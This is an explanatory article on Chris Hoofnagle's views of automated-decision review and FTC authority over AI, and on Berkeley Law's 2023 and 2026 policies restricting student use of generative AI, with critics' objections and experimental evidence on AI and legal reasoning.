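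Hoofnagle said that more than three dozen fully automated systems capable of killing people already existed, and that once adversaries such as Russia adopt the technology, defenders have to adopt it too. He argued that even a country that pledged not to use such weapons would need to develop them to learn their weaknesses, but this justifies research and testing, not deployment. He also supported the US military's insistence on human involvement, while noting that some warships already carry systems that select and fire at targets while an operator watches and can switch them off. Hoofnagle advises Palantir, which sells software to the US military, though it is unclear whether he did so in 2023.

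### Which decisions need a person

The main question Hoofnagle raised was which automated decisions deserve human review, meaning that a person re-examines them. Review is expensive, and he pointed out that there is little reason to automate if a person has to check every decision, so society has to decide which ones are important enough to review.

In Hoofnagle's account, American law gives people rights in a few areas. The government cannot stop someone's benefits because of a computer match alone, since the person gets a hearing. People's rights against private companies mostly concern the reports used to refuse them a flat, a job or a bank account. A bank can refuse a credit card automatically, and the applicant can only challenge the result afterwards. He said Europeans seemed to think that "everything is important", even why two people see different advertisements. He doubted that most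 Americans would want a legal process for that.

Suppose that a screening algorithm rejects one person's application for a flat, and that another person sees a different car advertisement from his neighbour.

In the United States, the FCRA's rights to notice, access and correction apply if the landlord used a screening company's report. They let the renter correct the record if the company has confused her with someone else. But the act doesn't let her demand that a person reconsider her application, so it won't help if the facts are right and the algorithm gave too much weight to an old debt. If the landlord ran its own software on her application form, there may be no report and therefore no notice.

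Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the refusal qualifies, the renter can usually give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. A landlord might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. But in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

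The man who saw a different car advertisement would almost certainly have no right to human review in either place, because the choice of advertisement hardly affects him. In Europe he can ask the advertiser for a copy of his data and tell it to stop using the data for direct marketing. The United States has no general federal law that grants these rights, though California gives its residents some similar ones.

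Hoofnagle's contrast is therefore right about access to data but overstates the difference in human review, which European law also reserves for important decisions. His advertising example is also an easy one. A person who never sees an advertisement for a flat loses the same opportunity as the rejected renter and is even less likely to find out. The American ban on housing discrimination can cover this case. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its software discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements.

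### Whether people can use their rights

Two studies that Hoofnagle co-wrote in 2023 cast doubt on any system that depends on individuals to make demands. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari et al., 2023) tested Californians' right to see the data that companies hold on them. (A "VCR" is a verifiable consumer request.) The researchers started with 160 popular Android apps and kept the 109 whose privacy policies mentioned the California law. They used each app for 15 to 20 minutes under an invented identity, on phones modified to record what the app transmitted, and then asked the developer for the data.

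Sixty-nine developers sent something, and 68 of them sent specific records. Only nine of those 68 disclosed everything the researchers had seen their apps collect. Eight others replied that they held no data, but seven of their apps had collected some. The missing items included location data from 21 apps. Some of the data had gone directly to other companies, such as advertising firms, and the researchers counted this as collection by the developer. A few developers also made requests difficult, and four demanded a signed affidavit. Compliance across all apps is probably worse, because the sample included only companies that had acknowledged the law.

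Potter, Corren and colleagues (2023) reviewed evidence on the GDPR in *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality*. They searched three databases, narrowed 2,234 articles to 150 with relevant evidence, and added 51 other papers, reports and web pages. In one survey they reviewed, taken before the GDPR took effect, about 40 percent of people said they would definitely use the right to have data deleted. In follow-up surveys one and two years later, only about 15 percent had used it. People do use rights that are easy to exercise or that protect something they value. In another study, about 66 percent of American consumers had opted out of retailers' marketing emails, and some customers of genetic testing companies kept a close watch on their data.

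The right to avoid automated decisions was one of the two rights Europeans knew least about. Potter and colleagues found no fines for violating it, though they missed at least one. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to contest its algorithm's decisions. Human reviewers also get tired, become complacent or bring their own biases, and there may not be enough of them. In one experiment, the right did not significantly improve people's sense that a decision was fair.

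The review supports Hoofnagle's idea of ranking decisions by importance, since people were keener to avoid automation in insurance, mortgages and exam results. But it suggests that a right to review will achieve little for the rejected renter if she has to discover and invoke it herself. The FCRA partly solves this by requiring the landlord to notify her. Potter and colleagues described a further step, in which a company might have to review and correct 5 percent of its files each year without waiting for complaints. At a tenant-screening company, this would catch some errors about people who never knew to object. The 5 percent figure was only an illustration, and they did not estimate what the reviews would cost.

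### Levine's warning about AI

In September 2023 Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, used Hoofnagle's history of self-regulation in an argument about AI. He was speaking at the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, an industry body that hears companies' complaints about their rivals' advertisements. In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, Levine (2023) said that the government had made a grave mistake by relying on self-regulation for online privacy and should not repeat it with AI.

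Hoofnagle appears only in the footnotes. Levine cited the 2005 report for the debate within the FTC around 2000 over whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. He cited the 2016 book for the conditions under which self-regulation works, and for the collapse of the industry codes once the FTC stopped calling for legislation. All three citations concern self-regulation and privacy. Levine made the application to AI himself, and he said he was not speaking for the Commission.

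Levine thought the National Advertising Division worked because it was independent, had a clear aim and had the FTC's backing. It also benefited from rivals' willingness to report one another's false claims. In AI, he said, people did not agree on the aims, and companies were all rewriting their privacy policies to collect more data. His argument about incentives is good, because a company has no reason to report a rival for something it does itself. He was less convincing when he blamed social media fraud, the decline of local news and teenagers' poor mental health on the lack of regulation, since he did not show that a privacy law would have prevented these problems.

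Hoofnagle had sounded more hopeful seven months earlier. He told BTLJ that people in the 1990s had ignored technology's downsides, whereas companies like OpenAI understood them. But he did not say that companies should regulate themselves.

### The FTC's powers since 2021

The FTC, which Levine wanted to police AI, had already lost its main way of getting people's money back. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had used for most refunds, let courts order a company to stop a practice but not to return money. That July the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the refund power, but the Senate did not.

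The FTC can still go straight to court for refunds when a company breaks certain rules or statutes. In 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds in a case the agency brought under a law on online subscriptions. For ordinary deception, the agency must win an administrative case and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which makes specific rules more valuable. Levine pointed to proposed rules against impersonation and fake reviews, which would let the agency seek money from people who used AI for either purpose. The FTC finalised both in 2024.

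The FTC then lost its independence from the president. In March 2025 President Trump removed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he told Slaughter only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld her removal 6–3 on 29 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Commissioners can still veto the staff's cases, as Hoofnagle described in 2016, but now risk their jobs if the president disagrees.

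Two days later the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement would treat developers as probably deceiving customers if they steer a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning covered companies that alter answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed its law, which banned "algorithmic discrimination". A policy statement shows companies how the FTC interprets Section 5. It is not a binding rule, and the FTC can issue one without the hearings that its formal rules require.

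The proposal has some basis in the ordinary test for deception. If a company sells a model as accurate and secretly changes its answers for another purpose, the omission could mislead a reasonable customer about something important. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller replied that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it had ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting new media under the First Amendment. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected to the government making itself the arbiter of truth and urged the agency to return to protecting consumers.

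Hoofnagle's 2023 interview suggests another difficulty, though he was not discussing this proposal. If every model reflects choices about which text to include and which requests to refuse, the FTC would have no unsteered answer to use as a baseline for measuring steering.

### Is existing law enough?

Officials and advocates who disagree about new legislation often agree that existing consumer law already covers much of AI. By 2023 the FTC had challenged false claims about money-making algorithms without an AI statute. In December 2023 it also acted against the kind of hidden system that had worried Hoofnagle. Relying on its authority over unfair rather than deceptive practices, it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition software that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It banned the company from using the technology for security for five years.

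This approach depends on the agency finding the problem and choosing to act, and it gives people the software misidentifies no right to demand a correction. Hoofnagle's former employer, EPIC, has supported both using existing law and passing new law. In 2025 it and other groups published a guide to how current law applies to chatbots for children and teenagers, and it has since helped draft a bill on chatbot safety.

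Others thought the FTC had gone too far even under existing law. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that the agency was punishing a company merely because someone might use its tool for fraud. He became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. His objection has some force, since a review generator can also help an honest customer write, but it would not apply to Rite Aid, which used facial recognition software on its own customers.

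The broad powers that Hoofnagle had praised in his book allowed the agency to bring the Rite Aid case, but they also allowed it to make its 2026 proposal. Now that the president can dismiss commissioners at will, the way the agency uses those powers is likely to change more sharply from one administration to the next.

### Hoofnagle's later remarks on AI

Hoofnagle appears to have made no public statement between 2024 and 2026 on liability for harm caused by AI, on AI agents that act for their users, or on state AI laws. The nearest thing is a section on AI in a 2025 revision of the data rights review, in which Potter and colleagues warned that models can memorise and reveal private information from their training data, and that nobody had a reliable way to remove one person's data without retraining the model. They called for clearer legislation, partly because developers had different policies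 on training models with customers' conversations. OpenAI used them unless people opted out, while Anthropic promised not to use them by default. Later in 2025 Anthropic also moved to an opt-out system for consumer accounts, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary policy.

Several of Hoofnagle's 2023 remarks about AI's limits are now out of date. He said there were only narrow tools and nothing "generalist", but a single model can now write software, interpret images and carry out long research tasks. He cited a study in which ChatGPT got about half the questions right on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month, got about three-quarters right. He also thought computers would miss new events that a lawyer should warn clients about, such as a court decision or a regulator's speech. Models that search the web can now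 pick up many of these events, though a lawyer still has to judge whether a warning is sound.

In 2023, Hoofnagle described AI as useful for a first draft or a short letter. In a May 2026 interview with Business Insider, reproduced in Econdash's *A professor who helped write UC Berkeley's strict new AI policy*, he said that it can in effect write a research paper "soup to nuts". His concern about hidden hiring filters also applies to more capable AI, because a better filter can still reject people without telling them why.

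## Berkeley Law's rules on student use of AI, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, about two months after his podcast interview, Hoofnagle and two colleagues drafted Berkeley Law's AI policy, one of the first formal ones at an American law school. Three years later he was a principal author of the much stricter policy that replaced it. Both policies apply unless an instructor chooses a different rule.

### The 2023 policy

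Berkeley introduced its first policy on 14 April 2023, shortly before final exams. According to a Reuters story reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Berkeley's Law School* (2023), students could use AI for research and to correct grammar. They could not use it in exams, to compose submitted assignments, or in a way that amounted to plagiarism, which Berkeley defines as repackaging other people's ideas. A student who had ChatGPT draft an essay and then reworded it would therefore break the honor code. Professors could set different rules if they gave students advance written notice.

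Hoofnagle told Reuters that the school wanted to keep students from breaking the honor code by accident. In a later interview with the Association of American Law Schools, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *'Faculty Perspectives' with Chris Hoofnagle* (2023), he called a ban on AI "impossible" because AI would soon be in every tool for research and writing. He gave the editor in Microsoft Word as one example.

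He also approached cheating as a security problem, asking what a determined attacker would do. A professor might try to defeat ChatGPT by telling students to build on an argument made in class, but a student could paste in the class transcript. A student could also split up the assignment, asking first for the most important metaphors in *Hamlet* and then for a short essay on some of them. Hoofnagle thought schools would find such students extraordinarily hard to stop. The 2023 policy did little to stop them and mainly clarified for honest students what was allowed.

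The UCLA Faculty Association pointed out that search engines and word processors already used AI, so it was unclear what permitting AI for research and grammar had changed.

### Why Berkeley replaced it

The school began to reconsider the policy in autumn 2025 after misconduct cases increased, according to The Law Reporters' *Berkeley School of Law Tightens AI Curbs as Debate Grows* (2026). In an interview with the New York Times, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI*, Hoofnagle said the permission to correct grammar had become a "get out of jail free card". Students accused of plagiarism replied that they had only corrected their grammar, but the correction had changed the paper, and some chatbots had altered quotations.

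Hoofnagle said the old policy had also allowed brainstorming, though Reuters did not mention this in 2023. Some students then announced that they had found the solution to a legal problem while chatting with AI. Hoofnagle told the San Francisco Chronicle that the AI had taken the solution from existing material and that this was plagiarism. GovTech reprinted the article as *Plagiarism Issues Prompt UC Berkeley Law School to Ban AI*. Hoofnagle said the typical problem was poor analysis of real cases, not citations of invented ones.

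Models could now write a whole research paper, and Hoofnagle told the Times that this took only minutes. That also made it much harder to distinguish helping with a paper from writing it. He did not give the number of misconduct cases, so it is hard to tell how much cheating had increased and how much more suspicious professors had become.

### The policy since summer 2026

The faculty voted to approve the new policy, Econdash reports, and the school announced it on 21 May 2026. It applies to all 1,120 students.

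The rule's first clause bans AI help with "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing" any work submitted for credit. Clio's *Inside Berkeley Law's New AI Policy* quotes the rule in full. In the policy's examples, asking a chatbot to brainstorm a thesis is conceptualizing, and asking it to propose a structure is outlining. Asking it to summarise a legal rule for a paper is drafting, asking it to find repetitive passages is revising, and asking it to fix grammar is editing. Students also may not write a paper in another language and have AI translate it.

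The second clause bans AI in exams for any purpose. Students may not even ask AI for an exam outline, the condensed course notes law students prepare beforehand. But Hoofnagle told the Chronicle that students could still use AI for study guides, which are hard to distinguish from exam outlines.

Under the third clause, students may not upload assignments, readings, slides or class recordings to generative AI systems. This rules out the transcript trick that Hoofnagle described in 2023. It also limits the private tutoring that he says the policy allows, because a student may ask a chatbot to explain a doctrine but may not upload the assigned reading.

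The policy lets students use AI to identify sources for a paper, such as cases and statutes. They remain responsible for accuracy, and citing a source that does not exist raises a presumption that they used AI in a prohibited way. A student who used a chatbot only to find cases but failed to check them could therefore be accused of prohibited use.

Clio, a legal software company, calls it backwards to let students use AI to find sources, since general chatbots are notorious for inventing cases. It would prefer a rule that distinguishes general chatbots from legal research tools that link to real cases. But a student can check in a minute whether a case exists, and she still has to read it after finding it. It would be harder for her to check where a chatbot got an idea.

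Instructors may depart from any of these rules if they do so in writing, give students appropriate notice and require students to disclose their AI use. Instructors don't need the dean's approval or a reason. A student who is unsure whether she may use AI for something must first ask the instructor and get a written answer.

### A request to correct grammar

Suppose a student finishes a seminar paper and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. The chatbot fixes her verbs but also rewrites several sentences and changes a word in a quotation from a judgment.

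Under the 2023 policy, a student could ask AI to correct her grammar but could not submit text that AI had composed. If the AI also made other changes and her professor accused her of plagiarism, she could say that she had asked only for grammar corrections. That might be true, and she might not have noticed the other changes. The school would have to decide how much rewriting counted as composing.

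Under the 2026 policy, the student's request breaks the rule even if the chatbot changes only a comma. The school no longer has to measure the changes, but it still has to find out that she used AI. If her instructor has given written permission for grammar correction, she may use the chatbot as long as she discloses it, and she is still responsible for the altered quotation.

The University of Chicago has tried to keep a distinction that Berkeley gave up, between correcting grammar and making substantive edits. William Hubbard, its law school's deputy dean, said in Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026) that Chicago did not prohibit grammar correction. University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023), since revised, defined a generative tool as one that drafts new material or makes "substantive edits". That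 definition left students free to have their punctuation corrected, but Chicago still had to decide which edits were substantive.

### Hoofnagle's reasons and doubts

Hoofnagle compares the policy to keeping calculators away from second graders, who need to learn arithmetic first. He argues that a lawyer who has never learned to analyse a case cannot tell whether a chatbot's argument is any good. He wants students to write "the best possible paper that the student is capable of", not the best possible paper. He calls himself "radically 'pro'" AI, teaches Python programming, and says that students can learn to use AI in separate courses. He accepts that law firms expect this skill and that students are asking to learn it.

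The calculator comparison is a good argument for learning the basics first, but it does not show how long students should wait before using AI. Hoofnagle mostly talks about first-year students, while the default covers all three years. His colleague Jonathan Glater told the Chronicle that a strict ban made sense in an introductory class but would be "weird" in an advanced class on using AI in practice. Glater thought the policy was flexible enough for him to teach one.

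Hoofnagle has acknowledged that the policy is hard to enforce. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, he called policing AI a "Sisyphean task" and conceded that the school "obviously can't ban search", now that search engines and the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw show AI summaries with ordinary results. He also told Reuters that he was nervous about the policy and not sure it would work, but that the school could not ignore the problem. His 2023 prediction that AI would be in every research tool has largely come true, but he has changed his view of whether a rule that the school can only partly enforce is worth having. The school has also moved some take-home exams into supervised rooms and runs them on software that locks down students' computers, which should prevent more cheating than the written rule can.

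### The objections

Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, called the policy "awful" and made five criticisms. Hoofnagle has not publicly answered them one by one, but some of his other remarks are relevant to them.

Chandler first criticises the policy for regulating the medium rather than the mental work. For example, the policy bars a student from getting a paper topic from a chatbot but not from a classmate. Hoofnagle's experience with the grammar defence is a partial answer, because the school had tried to regulate what AI did to a paper and could not reliably tell afterwards what it had done.

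Chandler also objects that the policy exempts the faculty. This criticism is weak if the policy is meant to train students, since professors are already trained. He describes the ban on uploads as an intellectual-property rule "wearing AI clothing". The transcript trick gives the ban another purpose, but doesn't explain why students may not upload a reading for private study.

His fourth criticism, that the main terms are ambiguous, is fair, as the exam outline shows. Under the policy, students who are unsure should ask, which may be slow when an instructor has a hundred students. His fifth criticism is that the policy covers anything connected to graded participation, with absurd results. But Hoofnagle says students may use AI to prepare for class, and the rule covers work "submitted for credit", which does not naturally describe answering a question in class.

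Chandler also rejects the defence that the prohibition is "only a default", because students will fear it and employers will read it. Hoofnagle replies that any instructor can opt out without justification. His 2005 comparison of telemarketing lists showed that an easy opt-out matters, but people could use those lists to opt out for themselves, while a law student has to persuade her instructor to do it.

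Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist who runs LawNext, argues that students need practice in supervising AI, including spotting invented citations and weak arguments that sound confident. If they first get that practice on the job, their mistakes can harm a client instead of lowering a grade. He suggests having students correct a deliberately flawed brief written by AI. He would find the policy more sensible if it covered only first-year students.

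Hoofnagle again answers that the basics come first and that Berkeley has AI courses. This answer is convincing for the first year. Its strength in later years depends on how many instructors opt out and how many students take those courses, and the school appears to have published neither figure. The policy would let an instructor assign Ambrogi's exercise by giving written permission for any AI use it involved.

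Donald Tobin, a former dean of Maryland's law school, and the student Samuel Irwin make a similar case in JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*. They note that every lawyer sanctioned for AI-invented citations was educated without AI, which proves little because nearly every lawyer who was not sanctioned was too. Their stronger point is that students with dyslexia must now ask for an accommodation to get help with grammar. Daniel Linna of Northwestern told the Daily Journal that the bans on grammar help and translation could also hurt students whose first language is not English, and that professors would enforce them unfairly because AI detectors are unreliable. Hoofnagle does not appear to have replied to either point.

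He also has supporters. Howard Wasserman, a law professor at Florida International University, wrote that the policy "should be the model for us all".

### Evidence on AI and legal reasoning

In the most relevant experiment, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota in autumn 2025. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. Students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo explaining the rule. They then answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources, spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, and revised that memo in 20 minutes. The researchers randomly chose half the students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first memo. All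 the students did the next two tasks without AI and used it for the revision.

The students with AI wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Once they lost the AI, they did about as well as the others on the multiple-choice questions and better on the client's problem, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the client's problem disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the law.

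The result may be due to better notes as well as better understanding. Students could consult their first memos while working on the client's problem, and those who had used AI had better memos to consult. On the multiple-choice questions, which students answered without notes, AI gave no clear advantage.

In the revision, students with weak memos improved them, but those with strong memos tended to make them worse. Schwarcz's explanation, which he said was speculation, is that AI made small changes that blurred the strong memos' meaning and that tired students missed them. This resembles Hoofnagle's complaint about grammar correction, though the task was a general revision.

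Clio argues that the experiment "cuts directly against" Berkeley's policy. The results are evidence against the idea that early use of AI always harms reasoning. But the experiment lasted three hours and included no first-year students, and the AI group was told to read the sources and check the output. Schwarcz bans AI for his own first-year students because there is no evidence yet on how it affects long-term skills. He would start training students to use it in their second year, when Berkeley's default still prohibits it for most graded work.

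Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, followed 211 undergraduates for a week. The students had 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay, and about half were allowed to use AI. On a test straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 6.7 percentage points more than the other group's 56.3 percent. A week later, the difference was 5.1 points. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations kept their test gains. Those who had it do the work for them wrote somewhat better essays at first, but that gain vanished when they had to write without it. The students chose how to use AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits Hoofnagle's distinction, which allows AI for tutoring but not for drafting.

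In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford cited a Cornell experiment in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner. He thought careless use carried some risk of lost skills, but good use offered a large opportunity.

*Generative AI in Legal Education* reports a two-year classroom experiment that compared prohibition, free use and structured training. Training gave students a clear advantage in the first year but a smaller one in the second, when more of them already knew how to use AI. The paper recommends that law schools let professors experiment instead of imposing one rule. Berkeley prohibits AI use by default, but its opt-out allows professors to experiment.

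### Since the policy took effect

As of early December 2026, Berkeley appears to have published no results from its new policy and no revisions to it. Other law schools have different rules. Chicago banned laptops, tablets and phones from required first-year classes, with limited exceptions, and moved exams for those classes into the classroom without internet access, according to TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026). The device ban is easier to enforce than Berkeley's rule because an instructor can see a laptop, but it does not control what students do at home. Columbia's new default, described in Law360's *New AI Policy At Columbia Law Permits Use Within Guardrails*, lets students use AI to support their learning but restricts its use in producing written work and original arguments.

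Berkeley's dean said in Law360's *Berkeley Plans AI Certificate Program For Law Students* that the school would probably also offer a certificate in the legal issues AI raises, and that these issues cannot be taught in isolated classes. The certificate would cover subjects such as intellectual property and the First Amendment, so it would not necessarily give students the supervised practice that Ambrogi wants.
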